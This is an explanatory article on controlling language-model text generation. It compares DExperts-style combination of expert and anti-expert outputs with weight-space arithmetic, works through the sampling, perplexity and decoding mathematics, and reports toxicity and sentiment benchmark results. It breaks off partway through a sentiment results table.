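# Steering a language model with an expert and an anti-expert: combining model outputs compared with combining model weights

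## What does it mean to steer a model's outputs or its weights?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software then picks one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. Steering a model means shifting the probabilities so that the text has a wanted attribute, such as a cheerful tone, or lacks an unwanted one, such as abuse, while staying fluent and on topic.

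*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) steers a model's outputs by combining three models: a general-purpose base model, an expert trained further on text with the desired attribute, and an anti-expert trained further on text with the undesired one. At every step, the method subtracts the anti-expert's next-token scores from the expert's, multiplies the difference by a steering strength α, and adds the result to the base model's scores. Applying the same arithmetic to the models' weights, the millions or billions of learned numbers inside each one, produces a single new model. Whether the two methods behave alike depends on how a model uses its weights to compute next-token scores.

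### From a context to a token

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which most early steering work ran, has about 50,000 of them. Given a context $x_{<t}$, meaning all the tokens before position $t$, the network computes one real number for each vocabulary entry. These numbers are the logits, $z$. They can be negative and have no fixed sum, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

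$$P(v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0 after the context "The film was". The exponentials of these logits sum to 11.11, and the calculation is as follows.

| Token | Logit | Exponential | Probability | After top-p with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.731 |
| long | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 0.269 |
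| awful | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 0 |

Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit does not change the probabilities, because $e^{z_v + c} = e^c e^{z_v}$ and the factor $e^c$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. For example, logits of 7, 6 and 5 give the probabilities in the table. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and each difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities: $z_a - z_b = \log\big(P(a)/P(b)\big)$. Log-probabilities differ from $z$ by one constant shared across the vocabulary, so they are also a valid set of logits, and we can add or subtract them instead of $z$.

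Multiplying the logits does change the probabilities. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 moves the probabilities to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Practitioners rescale logits deliberately when they set a temperature τ, which divides every logit before the softmax, so τ = 0.5 doubles them. A steering method that adds multiples of logits can sharpen a distribution in the same way, so some of its effect may have little to do with the attribute.

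The last step is to choose a token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that always taking the most probable token produces generic, repetitive text. Sampling from the whole distribution can make a sentence incoherent, because there are so many improbable tokens that one of them is chosen fairly often. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, blamed this "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens and proposed top-p or nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least $p$, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. In the table, "good" and "long" together reach 0.910, so with $p$ = 0.9 "awful" is discarded. The size of the set varies with the distribution, from a single token where the continuation is obvious to around a thousand where it is open.

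Nucleus sampling began as a heuristic. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later partly justified it in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proving that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has nonzero probability in the true distribution of text. These low-probability tokens matter particularly for steering, because adding to the logits can raise one of them above the threshold.

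### Fine-tuning, and two ways to measure its effect

The logits depend on the context and on the model's weights, a long list of numbers written as θ. Pretraining sets these weights. For each position in an enormous body of text, the training program computes the loss $-\log P(\text{actual next token})$, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the average loss. Fine-tuning continues this process from the pretrained weights, θ0, on a smaller, more specific set of texts. If those texts are friendly film reviews, fine-tuning produces new weights, θ+, that make such reviews more probable.

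Fine-tuning here updates the existing weights without changing the architecture, so θ+ has the same number of entries as θ0, arranged in the same way. Subtracting θ0 from θ+ entry by entry gives a task vector, which records every change fine-tuning made to the weights.

To tell whether a steered model still writes passable text, researchers usually report perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

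$$\text{Perplexity}(w_{1:n}) = P(w_{1:n})^{-1/n} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid w_{<i})\Big)$$

If a scoring model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/25, the text has a perplexity of 25, the same as if each token were picked from 25 equally likely options. Liu and colleagues used the larger GPT-2 XL to score text from GPT-2 Large, and the unsteered text had a perplexity of 25.45.

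Perplexity depends on how the scoring model cuts text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing figures only between models that share a tokenizer. A very high perplexity after steering is a bad sign, but a very low one may be too. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next one, so text stuck in a loop gets a very low perplexity. They argued for aiming at the perplexity of human writing.

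KL divergence compares two probability distributions directly:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(P \| Q)$ is the average, over tokens drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of how much more probable $P$ makes them than $Q$ does. It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ can change its value. If $P$ is the full distribution in the table and $Q$ is the truncated one, $D_{\text{KL}}(Q \| P)$ is $\log(1/0.910)$, or 0.094, while $D_{\text{KL}}(P \| Q)$ is infinite because $Q$ gives zero probability to "awful", which $P$ sometimes produces. Training procedures often add a KL penalty to the loss to keep a tuned model near its starting point.

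### Outputs at every token, or weights once

An expert, an anti-expert and a base model can be combined through their outputs or their weights. Output-space combination runs all three on the same context, adds their logits with chosen coefficients, applies the softmax and samples a token, then repeats the process for the next one. The models can differ in size and design as long as they share a vocabulary, so that the added logits refer to the same tokens. Weight-space combination adds the models' weights instead. The models must share an architecture so that every weight has a counterpart, but they are combined only once, and afterwards only one model has to run.

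In output space, the subtraction happens after the networks compute their logits, while in weight space it happens before. The order wouldn't matter if logits were a linear function of weights, but they aren't, because each layer's output is the next layer's input, so weights multiply other weights, with nonlinear functions in between. Given the same three models and the same α, do the two operations still produce the same text? Because sampling is random, producing the same text here means assigning the same probabilities to the next token in every context. Small differences can grow, because one different token changes the context for everything that follows.

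Surveys of steering seldom contrast steering outputs with steering weights. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, sort methods by whether they intervene in the prompt, training, the network's internal activations or the logits. Adding the weights of trained models fits none of these categories well, because it changes the parameters without further training.

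### Steering before DExperts

The methods that Liu and colleagues tried to beat date from 2019 and 2020, and each intervened at a different point. Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) changed the weights. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) took RoBERTa, a model that fills in masked words, and continued its pretraining on 2 to 8 billion tokens from one of four domains: biomedical papers, computer science papers, news or Amazon reviews. They wanted better classifiers, and the score on one task, identifying why one paper cites another, rose from 63.0 to 75.4. Continued pretraining on an unrelated domain usually left the model worse than no adaptation, so the choice of text mattered as well as the amount.

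To steer a model with DAPT, the same procedure is used with texts selected for an attribute. For their non-toxic version, Liu and colleagues scored OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, with an automatic toxicity classifier, kept the least toxic 2 percent, about 63 million tokens, and trained GPT-2 Large further on it. The resulting model generates as fast as the original. But each attribute requires training the whole base model, which requires access to its weights, and the finished model has no setting for the strength of the steering. Liu and colleagues add that such training can steer only toward an attribute, not away from one. Scaling or reversing the change in weights offers a way around the last two limits, but they did neither with DAPT. Continued pretraining has since become routine for teaching models a specialist field. *Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2024)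 describes its benefit as commonly accepted among practitioners, and *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) discusses its use for 3D printing.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduces PPLM, a method that steers a language model without changing its weights. To generate text $x$ with attribute $a$, PPLM combines a general language model with a classifier that recognises $a$, following Bayes' rule in the form $P(x \mid a) \propto P(x)\,P(a \mid x)$. The classifier can be as simple as a list of topic words or a single layer with about a thousand parameters per attribute. For each new token, PPLM runs the network and computes the gradient of the classifier's log-probability with respect to the hidden states stored for earlier tokens. It shifts those states along the gradient, typically 3 to 10 times, then runs the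 network again and samples the token.

Left unchecked, PPLM's steering drifts into nonsense that the classifier scores highly. Dathathri and colleagues therefore added a KL term that keeps the modified distribution $\tilde P$ near the unmodified $P$, and they sampled from the normalised product $\tilde P^{\gamma} P^{1-\gamma}$, with γ between 0.8 and 0.95. This is equivalent to combining the modified and unmodified logits as $\gamma\tilde z + (1-\gamma)z$. PPLM thus already combined outputs, using coefficients that sum to one, but only to prevent this drift.

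PPLM worked, but its results were uneven. Human judges found 46.9 percent of its passages on the intended topic, against 11.1 percent for plain GPT-2, with little loss of fluency. For sentiment, the success rate rose from 19.3 to 39.6 percent, but fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79 on a five-point scale. Generating several samples and keeping the best raised success to 73.7 percent and recovered part of the fluency. The larger drawback was time. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) measured 3.116 seconds per token for PPLM on GPT-2 XL, compared with 0.060 for the model alone. PPLM also needs access to hidden states, so it cannot steer a model that users can reach only through an interface returning token probabilities.

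GeDi, the method of Krause and colleagues, moved the intervention to the output. It uses a class-conditioned language model, one trained on texts that each begin with a label such as "positive" or "negative". At every step this smaller model runs twice on the same context, once with the desired label $c$ and once with the opposite label $\bar c$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the text so far, including a candidate token, belongs to the desired class:

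$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c)}{P(c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid c) + P(\bar c)\,P(x_{1:t} \mid \bar c)}$$

If the two labels are equally likely beforehand and the text has probability 0.04 under "positive" and 0.01 under "negative", the probability that the text is positive is 0.8. GeDi multiplies the base model's probability for the token by this number raised to a power ω, then renormalises. The working version also adjusts for the length of the text. Two runs are enough to score every token in the vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier would need a separate run for each candidate token.

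Contrasting the labels also removes what they have in common, which matters for anti-experts. When Krause and colleagues generated text directly from a model trained on film reviews, it tended to turn any prompt into a film review. Words like "cinematic" are probable under both labels, so comparing the labels cancels them out and leaves mostly sentiment. With that correction, a model trained only on film reviews could set the tone of book chapters.

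GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token on GPT-2 XL, far less than PPLM. GeDi needs a specially trained model that shares the base model's tokenization, and the training loss that made this model a better classifier also made it a worse predictor of text. GeDi has also performed poorly in some tests on newer models. When An and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, it produced the requested level of politeness 22 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for a plain prompt.

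GeDi's formula also has a limit, because a class probability cannot exceed 1. If one candidate token makes the text 99 times as probable under the desired label as under the opposite one, and another makes it 999 times as probable, their class probabilities are 0.99 and 0.999, assuming equal priors and no length adjustment. At ω = 1, GeDi therefore treats the two tokens almost identically, although their ratios differ tenfold. DExperts uses the ratio directly instead of computing a class probability.

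## How does DExperts combine its three models?

Written as a formula, the DExperts rule for the probability of a token $v$ is

$$\tilde P(v \mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big)_v$$

Given the same context, the base model outputs $z$, the expert outputs $z^+$ and the anti-expert outputs $z^-$. Liu and colleagues set the steering strength α to 2.0 for avoiding toxicity and to 3.2 for making text positive. For negative text, they kept the same models and used α = −3.2, because a negative α swaps the roles of the expert and the anti-expert.

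### From a sum of logits to a product of probabilities

For the base model $z_v = \log P(v) + c$, where $c$ is the constant shared across the vocabulary, and the other two models have their own constants, $c^+$ and $c^-$. Substituting these into the rule gives

$$z_v + \alpha(z^+_v - z^-_v) = \log P(v) + \alpha \log\frac{P^+(v)}{P^-(v)} + \big[c + \alpha(c^+ - c^-)\big]$$

The bracket is the same for every token, so the softmax ignores it. Exponentiating the rest and dividing by the total leaves

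$$\tilde P(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P(v)\left(\frac{P^+(v)}{P^-(v)}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad Z = \sum_u P(u)\left(\frac{P^+(u)}{P^-(u)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

DExperts multiplies each token's probability under the base model by a factor that measures how much more probable the token is under the expert than under the anti-expert. The factor is above 1 for tokens that suit the desired attribute, below 1 for tokens that suit the undesired one, and close to 1 for other tokens.

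The derivation also applies to attributes other than tone and toxicity. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use the same formula to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain facts. They do this to test financial forecasts on past years without the model drawing on what happened later. They tune one small model, the anti-expert, on the information to forget and another, the expert, on information to keep.

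Liu and colleagues call the combination a product of experts, Geoffrey Hinton's term for multiplying the probabilities of several models and rescaling the result. In an ordinary product, any one model can make a token very unlikely by giving it a probability near zero. Dividing by the anti-expert's probability has the opposite effect and greatly raises the probability of a token that the anti-expert rates near zero, whether or not the token makes sense in the text.

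Suppose the context is "It was a" and the vocabulary has three tokens.

| Token | $P$ | $P^+$ | $P^-$ | $P^+/P^-$ | Weight before dividing by $Z$, α = 1 | Result, α = 1 | Result, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1.200 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| bad | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.133 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| film | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

The base model gives "good" and "bad" equal probability. At α = 1 the odds become 9 to 1, at α = 2 they become 81 to 1, and at the 3.2 that Liu and colleagues used for sentiment they would exceed 1,100 to 1. Because the steering strength α is an exponent, small changes in it can change the odds a lot. As α grows further, the probability of the token with the highest expert-to-anti-expert ratio approaches 1, whatever its probability under the base model.

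The ratio for "film" is 1, so its weight stays at 0.2. Its probability still falls to 0.13 because the weight of "good" has grown and $Z$ is now 1.533.

Now suppose that both fine-tuned models were trained on movie reviews and give the word "film" a much higher probability. The expert's probabilities become (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and the anti-expert's (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The expert alone would produce "film" 60 percent of the time. The three ratios are still 3, 1/3 and 1, so DExperts gives the same result as before. Whatever the two models have in common cancels, as it does between GeDi's two labels, and only their differences change the base model's probabilities. Liu and colleagues relied on this in their sentiment experiments. They trained both models on movie reviews and found that either one, used alone, tended to turn any text toward movies.

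The cancellation depends on how closely the two models match. If the expert gave "film" a probability of 0.6 and the anti-expert 0.3, the ratio would be 2, and DExperts would multiply the word's weight by 4 at α = 2 and by about 9 at α = 3.2. Merchant and Levy encountered this kind of mismatch in formatting. When a large model writes a numbered list of stocks, a small model may assign high probability to a ticker symbol or a bullet after "1." where the large one would write something else. If only one of the small models shares the large model's formatting, the difference does not cancel, and the output can become unstable.

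### One decoding step, and why truncation comes first

To produce one token, DExperts goes through these steps:

1. All three models read the same context and compute their logits.
2. The software applies top-p truncation to the base model's distribution alone, with $p$ = 0.9 in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. It sets the logit of every discarded token to −∞.
3. It subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, multiplies the difference by α and adds the result to the truncated base logits.
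4. It applies the softmax and samples from the whole resulting distribution, with no second truncation.
5. It appends the sampled token to the context, which all three models read at the next step.

The expert and the anti-expert cannot restore a discarded token, because adding any finite number to its logit of −∞ still gives −∞. They therefore only redistribute probability among tokens that are plausible under the base model.

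The order matters because ratios are least reliable where probabilities are smallest. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a related method, which scores each token by a large model's log-probability minus a small model's. In one context where the correct continuation was "1961", the large model gave the meaningless token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both probabilities are close to zero, but the first is 37,500 times the second, so "NetMessage" scored higher than "1961".

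Suppose that an expert and an anti-expert disagreed by the same factor of 37,500 about a meaningless token to which the base model gives a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹. At α = 2 the factor is squared, to about 1.4 billion, which raises the token's weight to 4.2. If the ratios of the plausible tokens are near 1, their weights add up to about 1, so DExperts would pick the meaningless token roughly four times out of five. Truncating afterwards would not help, because the token would already be the most probable one in the vocabulary.

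Truncating after steering would also make the text less varied. In the three-token example, top-p with $p$ = 0.9 keeps all three tokens of the base distribution. If it were applied to the steered distribution instead, it would discard "bad" at α = 1 and keep only "good" at α = 2.

Because DExperts truncates the base model's distribution before combining the three models, it cannot introduce a token that truncation has removed. If a prompt is so gloomy that no cheerful token falls within the top 90 percent of the base model's probability mass, no value of α will produce one at that step.

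Li and colleagues also truncate first, but their threshold keeps every token at least a tenth as probable as the large model's most probable token. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) adds this threshold to a method that contrasts two prompts, on the grounds that software should not sample a token that is very unlikely under the normal prompt, however well it fits the prompt. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) also includes the threshold in its description of contrastive decoding.

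In contrastive decoding, the threshold also protects tokens that are obviously right. After "unic", both of Li and colleagues' models gave a probability near 0.99 to the fragment that completes "unicorn", so the difference between their log-probabilities was only 0.0006, lower than for bad continuations. DExperts needs this protection less because it adds the difference to the base model's logits. A token to which the base model gives a probability of 0.99 keeps its large weight when the expert and anti-expert give it equal probabilities.

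### Steering with an anti-expert alone

Sometimes only examples of unwanted text are available. Liu and colleagues tested a version for this case in which the base model also serves as the expert. Replacing $z^+$ with $z$ gives

$$z + \alpha(z - z^-) = (1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha z^-$$

This takes less compute because only two models have to run, but the subtraction no longer compares two models trained on similar text. For example, it could compare the anti-expert trained on movie reviews, whose probabilities are (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), with the original base model.

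| | good | bad | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Expert and anti-expert, α = 1 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Anti-expert only, α = 1 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Anti-expert only, α = 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

At α = 1, the odds of "good" against "bad" are 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, because there is no expert to raise them further. Doubling α restores the 9 to 1 odds, but it also reduces the probability of the harmless word "film" to almost zero. This happens because the anti-expert is both more negative than the base model and more likely to discuss movies, and the formula steers the output away from both.

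For this reason, Liu and colleagues paired their toxic anti-expert with an expert trained on non-toxic comments from the same dataset, though they acknowledged that no model is free of social bias. The expert was meant to match the anti-expert's style so that the style would cancel out. They suspected that the anti-expert-only version produced less fluent and less varied text because the contrast was weaker.

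*Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) tries to limit the collateral damage by penalising only tokens to which the unwanted model gives a higher probability than the base model does. The paper compares this restriction with plain subtraction on replies to 2,000 toxic forum messages. With Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023, the restriction lowered average toxicity slightly, from 0.208 to 0.201, and perplexity from 12.73 to 11.08. It would still penalise "film" in the table, because the anti-expert gives that word a higher probability than the base model does.

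The anti-expert-only formula is also the later form of contrastive decoding. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rewrote the method of Li and colleagues as $(1+\beta)$ times the large model's logits minus $\beta$ times the small model's, and noted the match with DExperts. They call the large model the expert, but in this report's terms it is both the base model and the expert, and the small model is the anti-expert. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the difference between the two models, which was Li and colleagues' original score, dominates the formula.

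### Interpolation, extrapolation and the starting point

Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, describe DExperts as interpolation between model outputs. To see the resemblance, start at the midpoint between the expert's logits and the anti-expert's, and move along the difference between them:

$$\tfrac12(z^+ + z^-) + \alpha(z^+ - z^-) = \big(\tfrac12+\alpha\big)z^+ + \big(\tfrac12-\alpha\big)z^-$$

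At α = 0 the result is the midpoint between the expert and the anti-expert, and at α = 1/2 it is the expert. Between those values both coefficients are positive, so the result is an interpolation. Above 1/2 the anti-expert's coefficient is negative, so the result is an extrapolation, a model more positive than the expert. Rofin and colleagues used the same algebra to combine model weights.

DExperts moves in the same direction but starts from the base model. Its path is parallel to the line through the expert and the anti-expert and usually never meets it, so "interpolation" describes the direction of the move better than where it ends. With the two models trained on movie reviews, starting at their midpoint and moving by α = 1 gives "good" a probability of 0.44, "bad" 0.05 and "film" 0.51. Starting at the base model gives 0.78, 0.09 and 0.13. The odds of "good" against "bad" are 9 to 1 both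 times, but starting at the midpoint keeps the movie-review style, which makes "film" more likely.

When the base model and the anti-expert are the same model, the rule becomes $(1-\alpha)z + \alpha z^+$. This gives the expert's own output at α = 1, interpolates between the base model and the expert at smaller positive values, and extrapolates past the expert at larger ones. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses this form with a single model that runs twice, once with the user's prompt and once without it. Setting α = 1 is ordinary prompting, and most of the paper's benchmark tests use 1.5, which exaggerates the prompt's effect. In the anti-expert-only version, the base model also serves as the expert, so every positive α extrapolates away from the anti-expert.

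At α = 1, we can also group the three terms as $z^+ + (z - z^-)$, which is equally correct because the sum is the same. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) points this out for a large base model ($z$), a small tuned expert ($z^+$) and the same small model before tuning ($z^-$). Grouped this way, the sum starts from the small tuned model and adds what the large model learned from its longer or larger pretraining.

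### Why the coefficients should sum to one

The coefficients of $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are 1, α and −α, which sum to 1 for every α. If all three models give the same next-token distribution, the combination leaves it unchanged. If the coefficients summed to some other number $s$, the combined logits in this case would be $sz$, which is the same as setting the temperature to $1/s$.

Suppose someone adds the expert but leaves out the anti-expert, using $z + \alpha z^+$ with α = 2. The coefficients sum to 3, so if the expert is an exact copy of the base model, the combination triples the base model's logits, which is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 1/3. The probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) become (0.47, 0.47, 0.06). The text would look more focused, and an experimenter might attribute this to the expert, even though it added no information about the attribute.

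Subtracting an anti-expert's logits without scaling up the base model's logits is worse. If the two models are identical, $z - \alpha z^-$ gives every token the same probability at α = 1 and reverses the ranking at α = 2, making "film" the most likely token, with probability 0.5. The factor $(1+\alpha)$ in the anti-expert-only formula prevents this. O'Brien and Lewis included it in their formula to keep contrast strength separate from sampling temperature.

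Dekoninck and colleagues solve the problem by dividing the combined log-probabilities by the sum of the coefficients. For example, they write one formula as the model minus 0.6 times a toxic version of it, so the coefficients sum to 0.4. Dividing by 0.4 gives $2.5z - 1.5z^-$, which is the anti-expert-only rule with α = 1.5. Comparing steering strengths across papers without checking for this division can be misleading.

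Coefficients that sum to one fix the temperature only where the models agree. Steering can still concentrate the distribution where they disagree, as in the example where "good" has a probability of 0.94 at α = 2.

### Averaging logits and averaging probabilities

Speech and text researchers combined language models long before DExperts. *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?* (2021) traces averaging of probabilities to Jelinek and Mercer in 1980 and averaging of log-probabilities to Klakow in 1998. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose one model gives "good", "bad" and "film" probabilities of 0.79, 0.01 and 0.20, and another gives 0.01, 0.79 and 0.20. Averaging the probabilities makes "good" and "bad" the most likely words, at 0.40 each, while averaging the log-probabilities and renormalizing makes "film" the most likely, at about 0.53.

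| | good | bad | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average of logits | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

Averaging two models' logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of their probabilities (the square root of their product) and rescaling. Before rescaling, this gives √(0.79 × 0.01), or 0.089, for "good" and 0.2 for "film". So "film" becomes the most probable token, even though it is neither model's top choice, because neither gives it a very low probability. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares averaging probabilities to a logical "or" and averaging logits to a logical "and".

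DExperts needs logits because its rule subtracts one model's output from another's, which can push probabilities outside the range 0 to 1, while logits can be any real number. Applying the rule directly to the probabilities of the first example, $P + \alpha(P^+ - P^-)$, gives (0.8, 0, 0.2) at α = 1, but at α = 2 it gives (1.2, −0.4, 0.2), which are not valid probabilities.

Subtracting logits loses a guarantee that averaging them provides. Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that averaging models' logits gives every outcome a log-probability at least as high as the average of the models' log-probabilities. The proof requires the normalising constant $Z$ to be at most 1, which holds for an average because a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean. With a negative coefficient, $Z$ can exceed 1. In the first example, $Z$ is 1.533 at α = 1, and the probability of "film" drops to 0.13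 although the base model, the expert and the anti-expert all give it 0.2.

The normalising constant has another consequence, because DExperts computes a new one for every token. Multiplying the formula over a whole text $x$ of $T$ tokens, and leaving truncation aside, gives

$$\tilde P(x) = \frac{P(x)\,\big(P^+(x)/P^-(x)\big)^{\alpha}}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

Each $Z_t$ depends on the tokens before it, so different texts have different denominators. DExperts therefore does not sample texts in proportion to the numerator, which is its formula applied to whole texts.

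*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much normalising at each token can differ from taking a product over complete strings, even for a plain product with no subtraction. The experiment multiplied GPT-2's probabilities under the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find people who are both. Compared with the product over complete strings, normalising at each token gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". This happened because "a" is a plausible first word under both prompts, even though the phrase it leads to is a poor answer.

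Chan and colleagues then scored the same 200 completions with a prompt asking for a favourite physicist and author. Those scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-string product and 0.090 with the token-by-token product. This was a toy test with one pair of prompts, but the gap arises because the normalising constant changes with the context, which also happens in DExperts. A token with high probability under the expert can lead to a sentence with low probability under the expert, and a rule that uses only next-token probabilities cannot account for this.

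## How well did DExperts steer text?

DExperts steered GPT-2 better than methods from 2019 and 2020 in nearly every comparison that Liu and colleagues ran in 2021, even though it chooses one token at a time without looking ahead. Later tests, mostly on larger models, gave more mixed results.

### Avoiding toxic text

Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) as the base model. To make the expert and the anti-expert, they fine-tuned other copies of GPT-2 on public comments that human annotators had labelled for a competition run by Google's Jigsaw unit. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators called toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no annotator called toxic.

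They then drew 10,000 nontoxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from web pages. With each method, they generated 25 continuations per prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. They scored the toxicity of every continuation from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, Jigsaw's automatic scoring service, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Variety is the number of different three-word sequences divided by the length of the text.

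| Method | Share of prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.520 | 25.45 | 0.85 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts only) | 0.518 | 32.58 | 0.86 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.464 | 40.61 | 0.86 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.02 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, small expert and anti-expert | 0.118 | 38.20 | 0.83 |
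| DExperts, large expert and anti-expert | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.84 |

At α = 2, DExperts cut the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 0.520 to 0.128. If every continuation had the same chance of being toxic, these figures would imply that about 2.9 percent of continuations were toxic with GPT-2 alone and about 0.5 percent with DExperts.

Training on civil text did little to stop the non-toxic expert from producing toxic text. After training on 1.4 million harmless comments, it still produced a toxic continuation for 46 percent of prompts, probably because such comments contain no examples of what to avoid. Its perplexity also rose because online comments differ from the web pages that the prompts came from.

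Subtracting the anti-expert accounts for most of the improvement. The version without a separate expert lowered the share to 0.191, but its perplexity doubled and its text became less varied. Adding the expert lowered the share further and recovered most of the fluency, as one would expect if the expert cancels the commenting style that the anti-expert also learned. Liu and colleagues did not report results for an expert with the base model as the anti-expert, so the table doesn't show how much the expert alone could lower the share.

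DAPT, which continues training the base model on selected text, can be compared fairly directly with DExperts because their perplexity, a measure of fluency, is almost the same. Nearly three times as many prompts led to a toxic continuation with DAPT as with DExperts. The two methods learned from different text, but DAPT's came from web pages that Perspective API had rated least toxic, which should have helped it because the test used the same scorer.

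GeDi also contrasts desired with undesired text, but it converts the contrast into a class probability. Liu and colleagues concluded from its weaker results that combining the models' outputs directly works better. But their experiment does not isolate the effect of that difference, because they ran the released GeDi model with its recommended settings, which include a penalty on repeated words that could itself raise perplexity. PPLM, which adjusts the network's hidden states, hardly changed the share of prompts that led to toxic text. It is so slow that Liu and colleagues tuned its settings on only twenty prompts.

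The expert and anti-expert could be smaller than the base model. Versions with 124 million parameters, about a sixth as many as the base model, reduced toxicity slightly more than the large versions did, but their text had higher perplexity. The large versions worked about as well on GPT-3's output as on GPT-2's.

Human ratings agreed with the automatic scores but showed a smaller effect. For 120 of the prompts, crowdworkers compared DExperts' continuations with those from GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi, with three raters for each of the 960 pairs. In each of the four comparisons, they judged DExperts less toxic more often than the other model. Against plain GPT-2, it won 10 percent more often than it lost, and the raters found the two equally fluent. A small margin would be expected if only about 3 percent of GPT-2's continuations are toxic, since most pairs would then contain nothing toxic.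 The raters did not see the non-toxic expert or the anti-expert-only version, so the only evidence about what each part contributes comes from automatic scores.

### How much training text it takes

Someone who wants to avoid a particular kind of harmful language may have few examples of it, so Liu and colleagues trained experts and anti-experts on five dataset sizes, from 40,960 to 10.24 million tokens. The smallest contains about 650 comments, less than 0.4 percent of the original toxic set, and fine-tuning on it took about three minutes on one GPU.

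Even a small set of training text was enough for DExperts to reduce toxicity to about GeDi's level. Toxicity here is the score of the most toxic of 25 continuations, averaged over 1,000 prompts. It was 0.527 for unsteered GPT-2 and 0.363 for GeDi. More training text reduced toxicity further. A small set may work well because DExperts uses only the difference between two models with almost the same training, and α amplifies that difference.

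### Controlling sentiment

For sentiment, the training sets were also small: 4,963 positive and 4,650 negative movie reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-5), whose reviews carry human ratings on a five-point scale. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether models trained on reviews could steer text about other things, so they took their prompts from general web pages. They generated 25 continuations of each prompt with GPT-2, labelled them with an automatic sentiment classifier, and chose three groups:

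- 5,000 neutral prompts, with 12 or 13 positive continuations.
- 2,500 negative prompts, with no positive continuations.
- 2,500 positive prompts, with 24 or 25 positive continuations.

Steering toward positive text produced the following percentages of positive continuations. CTRL is a 2019 model that takes a label at the start of the text, here "Reviews" and a rating of 5.0.

| Method | Neutral prompts | Negative prompts | Perplexity |
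|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 50.02 | 0.00 | 29.28 |
| PPLM | 52.68 | 8.72 | 142.11 |
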